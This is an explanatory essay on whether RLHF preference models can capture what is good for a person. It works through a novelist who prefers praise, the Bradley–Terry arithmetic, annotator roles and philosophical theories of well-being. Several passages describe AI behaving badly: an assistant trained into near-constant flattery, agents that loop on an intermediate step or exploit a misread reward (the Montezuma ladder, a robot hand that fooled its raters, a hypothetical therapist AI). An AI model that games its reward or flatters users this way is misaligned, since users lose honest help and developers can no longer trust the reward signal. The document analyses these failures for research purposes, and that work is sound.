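# Whether learned models of human preferences can capture what is good for a person, and which tests apply

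## What is a preference model, and what does "good for a person" mean?

A preference model, which engineers usually call a reward model, is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two options people would pick. AI developers build one from preference data, which records the options people chose or rated higher, and use its scores to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A person's good, also called well-being, welfare or prudential value, is what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers since Plato have argued about what that is. The two subjects are connected by the question of whether getting what one prefers is the same as faring well, a sign of it, or neither.

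### From comparisons to a score

The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human comparisons and fit a preference model to them. Third, the language model writes many responses, the preference model scores each one, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

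Most of the comparisons come from annotators, people paid to compare or rate responses. In the interface that Anthropic built for its early work on Claude, the annotator chats with the model and picks one of two answers. ChatGPT has sometimes shown ordinary users two answers side by side and recorded which they chose. In many interfaces, annotators also rate how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five or eight points (an even number leaves no room for a tie), but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. Developers rely on comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

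Fitting the model means finding scores that would make the recorded choices likely. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the chance that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them.

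To produce the scores, developers usually take a language model and attach a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. They then adjust the model's parameters, $\theta$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the whole dataset. The loss is small when chosen responses outscore rejected ones, and it grows quickly when the model confidently predicts the wrong winner. Developers normally run through the data only once, because further passes tend to fit quirks of the particular examples.

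An invented case makes the arithmetic concrete. A novelist asks an assistant for comments on her chapters. Ten times the assistant offers her two sets of comments, one mostly praise and one mostly criticism, and eight times she prefers the praise. She also wishes she wanted criticism, and what she cares about most is finishing a good book. Suppose that developers fit a model to her choices alone (real preference models pool the choices of many people), and that it gives every praising response one score and every critical response another. Write $\Delta$ for the gap between them. The total loss over her ten choices is

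$$-8\ln\sigma(\Delta) - 2\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.8$. Solving for the gap gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

Her two choices of criticism keep the gap from growing. At a gap of 3, the model would predict praise 95% of the time, and the average loss per comparison would rise from 0.50 to 0.65. The calculation includes neither the book nor her wish to want criticism.

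### From the score to the assistant's behaviour

In the last step, developers look for the version of the language model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy from before this stage began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because a model optimized too strongly for the score tends to get worse in ways the score doesn't measure. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate preference model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

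How often the novelist's assistant praises depends heavily on $\beta$. The best trade-off multiplies the original odds of praise over criticism by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If the assistant began by praising half the time, then with $\beta = 1$ it ends up praising in 80% of its replies, which happens to match her choices. With $\beta = 0.5$ it praises in 94% of them, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of praise are about a million to one. So a preference model can reproduce her choices perfectly, including the two for criticism, while an assistant trained on it practically never criticises.

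Developers no longer rely only on human comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model reads a prompt, two responses and a written principle, and picks the response that is better and fits the principle more closely. Developers then train on those picks as they would on human ones. They also have language models grade responses against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single prompt, often with weights. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but not very biased, while AI-generated data is consistent but systematically biased. He thinks AI feedback has clearly not replaced people completely.

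When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. Later that year, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still listed "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. Google (2026) also lists human-preference data in a summary of Gemini's training data.

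Written principles change the basis for comparing responses. If an annotator picks the comments on the novelist's chapters that she likes better, and a language model picks the ones more faithful to a principle of honesty, they could easily make different choices. In its summary of the constitution, Anthropic describes a Claude that treats users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Whether people's decisions match what is good for them depends partly on what "good for" means.

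### What is good for someone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes what is good for a person from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good *for* the painting. Moral goodness is also different from well-being. Giving money to charity is morally good, but it may not make the giver's own life go better. The novelist might write a better book by including a friend's secret, which could be good for the novelist but still wrong.

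Some things are good only as means. Harsh criticism of a chapter, for example, is useful to a novelist if it leads to something else, such as a good book or the pleasure of having written one. Theories of well-being are about what is good for a person in itself. A full theory needs to include both a list of the things that make a life better and an explanation of why they do. Two philosophers can agree that pleasant experiences belong on the list but disagree about whether they belong there because they are pleasant or because people want them.

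Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, which has the awkward result that a barely conscious oyster would have a better life than any human being if it lived long enough. J.S. Mill added quality as a third measure, so that reading Shakespeare could outweigh any amount of animal pleasure. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. Anyone who plugged in would have whatever experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, and wouldn't know that none of it was real. Many people think that plugging in would be a mistake even if they considered only their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating this as a quick refutation, since hedonists can try to explain the intuition away. For a hedonist, the novelist's taste for praise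 is only weak evidence of what is good for her, because praise is pleasant on the day, but a book she is ashamed of could deprive her of more pleasure over the following years.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that she gets what she wants. Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that what she wants has to happen, but she need not feel satisfied. The novelist on the experience machine therefore does not fulfill her desire to write a great novel, however it feels to her. Most desire theorists count only desires for things wanted for their own sake. Heathwood gives the example of a skier who wants snow in the mountains only for the sake of her trip. If she cancels the trip, the snow does her no good.

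There is less agreement about how to count satisfied desires. One method adds up all the satisfied desires in a life, and another identifies the whole life that the person most wants to lead. Derek Parfit objects to the first method with the example of a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. Adding up the satisfied cravings makes the addiction look like a great benefit. By the same method, an assistant that taught the novelist to crave praise and then praised her daily would seem to benefit her greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more basic objection, drawn from Aristotle, that people want to write great novels because they think doing so is good, rather than thinking it good because they want to do it.

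Objective list theorists hold that some things make a life better for reasons other than pleasure or satisfied desire. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples, and achievement is a natural one for the novelist. Some of these theorists offer only the list, while perfectionists explain why its items are good by appeal to the development of human nature. On such a view, finishing a good book could be good for her even if she took little pleasure in it and no longer much wanted to. Critics call this elitist. One response is a hybrid theory, on which the items benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. Another is that accepting a theory of well-being doesn't justify interfering in people's lives, so someone can hold a demanding view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism.

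### Choice, preference, desire and value

None of these theories equates what is good for the novelist with her having chosen praise eight times. Desire theories come closest, but even in those theories, several things separate a click from a desire.

A choice is an act, such as the novelist's click on one of two responses. A preference is the ranking that usually lies behind the act, but she might click by mistake, without reading to the end, or because the form allows no tie. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman criticises attempts to define preferences in terms of choices or of self-interest. Hausman's own definition is the title of Lehtinen's (2013) review of the book, *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*. "Total" means that a preference reflects everything the person considers relevant, which may include other people's interests.

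A person can desire something without comparing it with anything else. *Desire* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) gives the example of a woman who wants tea. She tends to make some, finds the thought of it pleasant, keeps thinking about it and judges that it seems a good idea. Philosophers dispute which of these tendencies is essential to desire. The novelist can want both praise and criticism on the same afternoon, and she only has to rank them when the assistant offers both. Her wish to want criticism is a desire about a desire. The book is a personal value, something she stably cares about for its own sake, identifies with and treats as a reason.

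### Does preference make up welfare, or indicate it?

The constitutive claim is that being well off consists in getting what one prefers. The evidential claim is that preferences are only evidence, strong or weak, of what is good for a person. Heathwood traces how economists moved from the evidential claim to the constitutive one. In 1920, A.C. Pigou wrote that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, which he measured indirectly through people's desires, as expressed in money. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and kept only the preferences. In 1977, John Harsanyi wrote that in judging what is good for an individual "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

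Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the constitutive claim for two reasons. People often prefer things for reasons other than their own interest, and false beliefs can lead even a self-interested person to prefer what is worse for her. The second reason is less decisive than it looks, because a desire theorist can reply to it. Heathwood discusses a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has become allergic to cherries. A desire theorist can say that getting the pie is good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because being ill will frustrate so many of his other desires. Others respond by counting only informed preferences, and *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) defends this version of the constitutive claim.

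The evidential claim needs conditions, since not every preference is good evidence. Hausman and McPherson consider preferences reliable indicators when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* takes a more explicit list of conditions from Hausman's 2012 book, including that the person has true beliefs about the feasible alternatives.

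The novelist does well on self-interest, because the comments are for her own book. She does less well on information, because she sees only two responses at a time. She may turn down criticism because it is badly written, without ever seeing a better version. Competence is the most doubtful condition, because she judges comments on her own work shortly after reading them, and her wish to want criticism suggests that she does not fully trust her own taste.

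A paid annotator in her place would not meet the self-interest condition. The annotator is comparing comments on someone else's chapters, so the choice is at most evidence of what the annotator thinks would help or please a novelist. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Having a stranger judge the answers may reduce the reward for flattery, but it also removes the main reason to read the choice as evidence of what is good for the chooser.

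Sarch (2015) raises a further difficulty in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Someone still has to show that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of what is good for a person, or at least the best evidence available. For the novelist, this would require a measure of how she is doing that does not depend on her choices between comments, such as whether she finishes the book and what she thinks of it a year later.

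## What do the scores of a preference model stand for?

Most annotators compare answers to other people's questions, following a company's instructions. The job an annotator was doing determines what her choice shows about what is good for the person who asked.

### Three jobs for an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes extension, evidence and authority as possible roles for annotators. In extension, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to rate every response. A good annotator answers as the designers would, and they can overrule her whenever she doesn't. In evidence, annotators tell the designers something they don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or what the public thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. In authority, annotators act as a "mini-legislature".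 Their choice gives the designers a reason to act because of who made it, even if the designers think it mistaken. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has this authority. A group might have it if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the designers have agreed to respect its decisions.

Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", answered annotators' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic, in a paper from the same year, let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't filter them by agreement, which Coyne reads as an example of evidence. His example of authority is "jury learning", a method in which a practitioner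 chooses which groups of annotators should decide whether a comment is toxic, and in what proportions.

Under extension, a high score means roughly that the designers would approve of the response. Their approval is evidence of what is good for the novelist only if they were trying to judge that and knew enough about her to get it right. Under authority, a representative group may be entitled to decide whether an assistant should take sides on a disputed election, but its vote can't make a set of comments good for the novelist.

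Evidence is the most promising of the three. If developers asked annotators which response would do this particular person more good, and picked annotators who could tell, the scores would be evidence, as a doctor's opinion is. Developers have usually asked something vaguer. The InstructGPT annotators had to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and as Coyne points out, that leaves an annotator guessing whether to apply company policy, her own standards or those of the community. He suspects this partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

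None of the three jobs supports the constitutive claim, because under that claim only the user's own preference counts. When a ChatGPT user picks between two answers to her own question, her choice comes closer to supporting it, since she is at least choosing for herself.

The way developers ask people for their preferences also affects the answers, even when people's goals stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants a driving game in which they lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Participants then compared pairs of short routes in three groups of about 40. One group saw how many points each route collected, a second saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play, and a control group saw neither number. Nobody told the first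 two groups to use the numbers, but their preferences moved towards the number they saw. Training people to judge routes in one of these two ways had a similar effect, and changing only the wording of the question had an effect in some settings.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as good news, since developers can teach annotators to answer the way the learning method assumes. But it is a problem for anyone who reads the scores as a record of what people want, because every participant had learned the same point system and the differences in their answers came from the interface. A person judging advice about her own life might be harder to sway than these participants, who were playing for assigned points. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which annotators overrode their own judgment because they believed their answers would train an AI system and wanted to instil certain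 norms in it. Such an annotator might reject flattering comments that she would have enjoyed herself.

### One lead for every user

Developers normally fit one model to everyone's choices. Suppose that 100 annotators each compare a praising set of comments with a critical one, and 70 prefer the praise. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives praise a lead of

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{70}{30} \approx 0.85,$$

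and the model gives that lead to every user who sends the same prompt. The figure would be the same if all 100 annotators were mildly inclined towards praise, each choosing it 70% of the time, or if 70 of them always wanted praise and 30 could not stand it. In the second case the lead describes nobody.

Training can make matters worse for the 30. An assistant that began by praising half the time, trained with the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.1, would end up favouring praise by about 4,800 to one. Some developers take a majority vote before fitting the model, which removes the 30 from the data altogether. Coyne discusses this as "majoritarian collapse". He thinks it can happen when developers treat disagreement as noise, which makes sense if annotators are copying the designers but not if they are there to represent a population whose members differ.

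The obvious remedy is to fit a separate model to each person. The model fitted to the novelist's own ten choices scored praise 1.39 higher than criticism. A model fitted to a colleague who chose criticism seven times out of ten would score criticism 0.85 higher, and neither person's choices would affect the other's scores. Jury learning is a partial remedy, because it models each annotator separately and combines their predictions only afterwards.

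A model of one person needs data from that person, though, and ten choices are very few. A rough 95% confidence interval for the novelist's lead runs from about −0.16 to 2.94, so her true rate of choosing praise could be anywhere from 46% to 95%. Developers can narrow the range by adding data from users who have made similar choices, but then the estimate again depends partly on what other people like. They could also collect thousands of her choices, which would show accurately what she picks and so solve the problem of pooling. The remaining problems, however, arise even for a single person with unlimited data.

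### A ranking with no zero

Because a preference model's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, the scores have no natural zero. Developers could even add a different number for each prompt. If $c(x)$ is any quantity that depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the response, then

$$\big(r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

and the data fit the shifted scores exactly as well as the originals.

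Suppose someone asks for a plan to lose ten kilos in a month. Both responses are dangerous, but one is better written, and 80% of annotators prefer it. Scores of 2.39 and 1.00 fit their choices perfectly, and so do scores of −5.00 and −6.39, because the fit depends only on the difference between the two scores. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that a plan would do the person any good. And if the winning diet plan scores higher than the winning reply to a question about mortgages, that doesn't show it helped its reader more, because the scores for each prompt may be shifted by a different constant. A trained model does output a particular number for each response, but comparisons within a prompt don't determine how high or low that prompt's scores are overall.

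Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order of preference. They are right about training, because the constant adds the same amount to the objective whatever the assistant does, so training produces the same assistant. But the absolute level of the scores matters for other questions, such as whether the assistant should answer at all, or whether someone is better off for having used it.

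Developers could give the scores a zero point by offering annotators a third option, such as no reply. If 90 out of 100 annotators preferred no reply to the better diet plan, the plan's score relative to no reply would be $\ln(10/90) \approx -2.20$. This would be an improvement, but zero would mark where people are indifferent between an answer and no reply, and the person who asked for the plan may well prefer a harmful answer to no reply.

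### Means, ends and mistaken beliefs

A choice between two options can also mix what a person wants for its own sake with what she wants only as a means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice is the same in both cases, but a helpful assistant would cook more vegetables in the first and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

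De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who wants a flu vaccine only because she wants to avoid flu. On his account, the vaccine's value to her is any value she places on it for its own sake, plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she cares about. If avoiding flu is worth 10 to her and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, the vaccine is worth 2. If she comes to think it useless, it is worth nothing to her, although her attitude to flu hasn't changed. A single score of 2 for "vaccinated" does not show whether she values the vaccine for its own sake or for its expected effects.

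Marklund and colleagues prove that this confusion can be disastrous. Their model has three states, which one can think of as waiting, doing a chore and enjoying a reward. Waiting is worth 0 per step, the chore is worth −1, and the reward is worth some large amount. The person wants an AI agent to cycle through these states repeatedly. Leaving the waiting state takes a long time, and each visit to the reward sends the agent back to waiting. The agent can also stay at the chore indefinitely.

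Suppose the reward is worth 100 points and the average wait is 100 steps. One circuit then takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned score for the chore is 5 instead of −1, because it includes a little credit for leading to the reward. An agent that completes the circuit collects 105 points in 102 steps, about 1.03 per step, while one that stays at the chore collects 5 per step. An agent trained on these scores will therefore do the chore forever. By the person's own standard, it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

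Ordinary methods can produce scores like these. People may choose a step both for what it gives them and for what they expect to follow from it. If the method assumes that they consider only what the step gives them, then with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the score it learns for a state equals the state's total expected future value plus a constant, rather than what the step itself gives. Marklund and colleagues show that an agent trained on those scores gets stuck at the chore in their model.

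These theorems apply to a simplified setting, and the paper acknowledges that real preference models are unlikely to mix means and ends in exactly the way its definition requires. It does cite a similar case from earlier experiments with Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent trained on learned scores climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The paper also gives a hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The therapist's scores reward getting patients to resist an urge for one minute, so it keeps repeating this step and never moves on to the longer periods that would cure them.

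Both cases involve long sequences of actions. Chatbot training has mostly scored one reply at a time, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, which leaves less room for an agent to get stuck. The problem of interpretation arises even with one reply. When the novelist picks praise, she may enjoy it, or she may believe that only encouragement will get the book finished. In the second case her choice reflects what she cares about most, but it is only as reliable as her belief.

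People can also be wrong about what is on the screen. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, people who wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object rewarded it when it had only moved between the object and the camera. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modeling such beliefs explicitly, so that developers can infer from the feedback what the person values. Even then, the feedback may fit several sets of values. The paper calls a model of someone's beliefs "complete" if any two sets of values that would produce the same feedback also agree on how good the actual outcomes are. With the robot hand, a developer would need to know that the viewers thought the hand was touching the object. With the novelist, he would need to know what she thinks praise does for her writing, which he can't learn from her clicks.

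### Different values, the same choices

Missing information about beliefs is only part of the difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They model the person as a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her behaviour $\pi$, so $p(R)=\pi$. The observer knows $\pi$ and has to work out $R$.

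A person's reward function can't be inferred from her behaviour without assumptions about her planner, the process that turns rewards into choices, because any reward function can produce the observed behaviour under some planner. The novelist might want praise and occasionally click on the wrong response, want criticism but lose her nerve eight times out of ten, or want neither and click out of habit. All three accounts predict her choices equally well, and more clicks of the same kind would not separate them. Her wish to want criticism seems to favour the second account, but the click data don't include that wish. This ambiguity matters in practice because, whatever policy an assistant adopts, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

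Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't identify a person's preferences by choosing the simplest theory that fits her behaviour, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Once the behaviour itself is given, some absurd explanations are very short, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does, or that she wants, above all, to do whatever she in fact does. A sensible explanation has to include much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways the price people will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart, hardly any longer, in which the person wants the exact opposite and is exactly wrong about how to get it.

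The argument's weak point is the claim that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it mainly with informal arguments. Human behaviour is very complicated, and the shortest program that generates it might well work through real wants and biases. A similar argument would also seem to apply to physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty initial state and a law that lists every later event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

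The mirror image is harder to dismiss. A physicist who only wants to predict events can use either of two equivalent descriptions, but an assistant that has to help the novelist needs to know which description is right, because the two imply opposite actions.

People routinely work out what others want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) reports an experiment in which participants explained someone's choice of where to eat. They favoured explanations based on preferences or false beliefs, for example that the person didn't know a doughnut shop was open, over explanations based on inconsistency over time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in such judgments. They attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, which they think nobody could have learned from behaviour alone.

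Several researchers have suggested what those assumptions might be. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that people mostly make sensible use of limited time and attention. On that assumption, a considered choice counts for more than a hurried one, and the theory that the novelist is perfectly wrong about everything becomes very unlikely. De Font-Reaulx would use what is already known about the person. If Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Anyone who knows that he hates anchovies will conclude that he made a mistake. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) adds assumptions about how to settle conflicts within a person, for example that moral values outweigh matters of taste, and warns that a full list would be hopelessly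 complex to write by hand.

These replies make the problem look manageable, but anyone who gives them has accepted the main point, that behaviour has to be combined with a further assumption. Preference models already contain one. The Bradley–Terry formula treats every choice of the lower-scoring option as random, so if the novelist picks praise over criticism eight times out of ten, it implies that she wants praise and that the other two choices are noise. The formula is convenient and often predicts well, but neither is a reason to think that it is true of her. If she wants criticism but regularly loses her nerve and picks praise, the formula gets her wants backwards.

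### Preferences in place of values

Researchers who train AI systems to follow human values seldom say what a value is. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 influential papers on the subject published between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a substitute for them. Only 9% based values on principles, and about 91% did not refer to any specific group of people whose values the AI should follow.

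The exact percentages should be read with some caution. Smart and colleagues found their papers by following citations from four well-known works, most of them landmarks of RLHF, which is likely to turn up a lot of work based on preferences. They also disagreed fairly often about whether a paper defined values. Two readers gave the same answer 75% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22. Kappa was 0.47 for the question of preferences or principles, so the 82% is more reliable than the 79%. A separate review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), similarly found that definitions of "value alignment" were often shallow or missing.

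Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to put preferences in place of values, mainly because people construct their preferences, often on the spot, out of reasons and values such as honesty, beauty or health. If we know that someone prefers A to B but not why, it is hard to predict what she would want in a new situation. For example, if the novelist turned down a critical response because it was rude, she might welcome a polite one that made the same points, but politeness would make little difference if she couldn't bear to hear that the plot didn't work.

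They also argue that people's values don't always fit on a single scale. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two and yet not regard them as equally good. If they were exactly equal, adding a small sum of money to one option should make her prefer it, but for many people facing this choice it would not.

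A preference model cannot represent two options as incomparable, because it gives each option one number and any two numbers are either equal or ranked. The data tends to hide this problem too. Annotators have to rank the options if the form allows no tie, and if it includes "can't tell", researchers may drop those answers before training, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that a rough summary can still be useful. A complete list of someone's preferences over every possible future would be impossibly long and would give no guidance in a situation that wasn't on it. Scores are popular because they are compact. Within a limited task, people will usually trade one consideration against another, so a single scale can describe their preferences well enough. If the novelist wants a paragraph cut by a third, she can weigh rhythm against clarity, and a model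 that has learned how she weighs them could save her a lot of time.

For an assistant that helps with everything from punctuation to career decisions, they would drop preferences as the target. They think it should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated and agreed on by the people it affects. The novelist's choices would still matter on this view, because a good assistant pays attention to what its user likes. It could also ask her what she wanted the comments for.

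## Which tests can be put to a claim about someone's good?

An assistant would learn more by asking the novelist what she wants the comments for than it does from her clicks, but it still would not know whether her answer reflects what is good for her. No instrument measures a person's good directly, so philosophers argue about the conditions that anything called good for someone has to meet.

### Where the tests come from

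In *Naturalism and Prescriptivity* (1989), the philosopher Peter Railton begins by noting that people ordinarily treat claims about someone's good as true or false, defend them with evidence and use them to explain things. In one of his examples, a man has had fewer wild swings of enthusiasm and disappointment since experience gave him a clearer idea of what is good for him. Railton calls this the descriptive side of such claims. They also have a prescriptive side, since a friend who tells a novelist that criticism would be good for her is recommending it as well as reporting a fact.

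It is not obvious how one fact could both make a claim about someone's good true and guide action. Some philosophers have treated claims about value as expressions of attitude rather than descriptions. J.L. Mackie concluded that moral claims are all false, because nothing in the world could do both. Railton tries to account for both by identifying a person's good with an ordinary natural property. He uses hedonism as his example, which identifies a person's good with happiness, although he finds another view more plausible.

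*Peter Railton's Moral Naturalism* (2019), a blog post that sums up his argument, lists five demands on identifying a person's good with some property. The property has to be what people are talking about when they call something good for a person. It has to exist and explain some of what happens. It has to guide people for a reason and not by luck. The identification may revise the ordinary idea of a person's good only a little, which rules out identifying it with whatever is full of cholesterol. And people who learn of the identification should still be willing to let the property guide them. Happiness does well as a guide because, according to Railton, it is psychologically impossible to experience happiness without feeling its attraction.

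The motivation test comes from the demand for guidance. Railton reports a sense that no theory of rationality can show that every rational person must pursue some good, whatever she cares about. If none can, something can guide a person only through what can attract her, so a claim passes the motivation test only if she could care about the thing said to be good for her. In the novelist's case, both praise and criticism pass. She usually picks praise, and her two choices of criticism suggest that it can attract her too.

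Requiring only that a person be able to care about something makes the test easy to pass, since the novelist could probably learn to care about stamp collecting. L.W. Sumner requires more in *The Subjectivity of Welfare*. He describes well-being as a life's value "for the individual whose life it is", and he explains this connection by the person's own attitudes. In a 1996 book, which Raibley (2010) quotes in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, Sumner says any theory must make well-being depend on "the things you care about, attach importance to, regard as mattering". The fit test therefore considers how important something is to a person, not just how strongly she wants it. A diner may have an unusually intense desire for the waiter to bring some ketchup, but Raibley finds it implausible that getting it does her a great deal of good. The novelist cares most about finishing a good book,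 so her preference for praise passes the fit test only if praise helps her do that.

The justification test comes from the descriptive side. If people defend claims about someone's good with evidence and argument, it makes sense to ask why a thing is good for her. "Because she prefers it" is a full answer only if the constitutive claim is true. To pass the test, a claim needs reasons beyond the preference itself. The novelist can say that criticism is good for her because it shows her where the plot fails. She might say that praise is good for her because it keeps her writing, which is a good reason if it is true. If she can say only that she would pick praise again, she has given no reason beyond her preference.

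The motivation test is too strong if it says that one option can be better for a person than another only if she actually prefers it. Sobel (1997), in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, shows that this seemingly modest necessary condition guarantees that she never prefers the worse option. If she prefers X to Y, she does not prefer Y to X, so Y cannot be better for her, and X must be at least as good for her as Y. Sobel's counterexample is someone who, for moral reasons, would rather save ten thousand acres of rainforest than get an important promotion, though the promotion could still be better for her. This matters for preference models because they learn only from comparisons. A motivation test based on which option she ranks higher would come close to assuming the constitutive claim.

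The test should not require her agreement either. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, describes John, who believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When one of his everyday desires is satisfied, John says that this does not benefit him. A desire theorist has to say that he is mistaken, and Alwood argues that every theory of well-being has to allow for mistakes like his.

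### Who would reject which test

None of the tests is neutral between theories of well-being.

| | Motivation test | Fit test | Justification test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonists | Usually accept, since pleasure attracts people | Reject: pleasure counts even if the person thinks it unimportant | Accept: pleasure is the reason |
| Desire theorists who count actual desires | Accept | Reject, if they weigh desires by intensity | Reject: a desire needs no further reason |
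| Values theorists, such as Raibley | Accept | Accept | Accept only if the person's own values count as reasons |
| Objective list theorists | Reject for at least some goods | Reject: the person's concerns do not set a good's weight | Accept: the worth of the thing is the reason |
| Hybrid theorists | Accept | Depends on how they weigh goods | Accept |

Heathwood's *Subjective theories of well-being* (2014) gives the example of Henry, who studies insects on a philosopher's advice and never cares about what he learns. An objective list theorist who counts knowledge as a good has to say that Henry's knowledge benefits him anyway. But few objectivists need to reject the motivation test in every case. Sobel describes a reasonable objectivist who lets preference settle which ice cream is best for someone, but holds that a seriously unequal relationship is bad for her whatever she thinks of it.

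Perfectionists can supply the connection that Sumner asks for without mentioning attitudes, by saying that a person's well-being is hers because the excellence is hers. Sumner objects that someone could look back on an excellent life and sensibly wonder whether a less excellent one would have been better for her. Sobel replies that she could just as sensibly wonder whether she should have pandered less to her own attitudes, so the objection applies equally to Sumner's own view. Nearly everyone considers it plausible that a person's good must resonate with her, but *Why should Welfare 'Fit'?* (2017) finds surprisingly little argument for this idea.

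So failing a test does not prove harm. If an assistant's praise pleased the novelist but did nothing for her book, it would fail the fit test, but a hedonist might not mind as long as the pleasure lasted. Developers who were happy with that result would be relying on hedonism, knowingly or not.

### Theory, data and model

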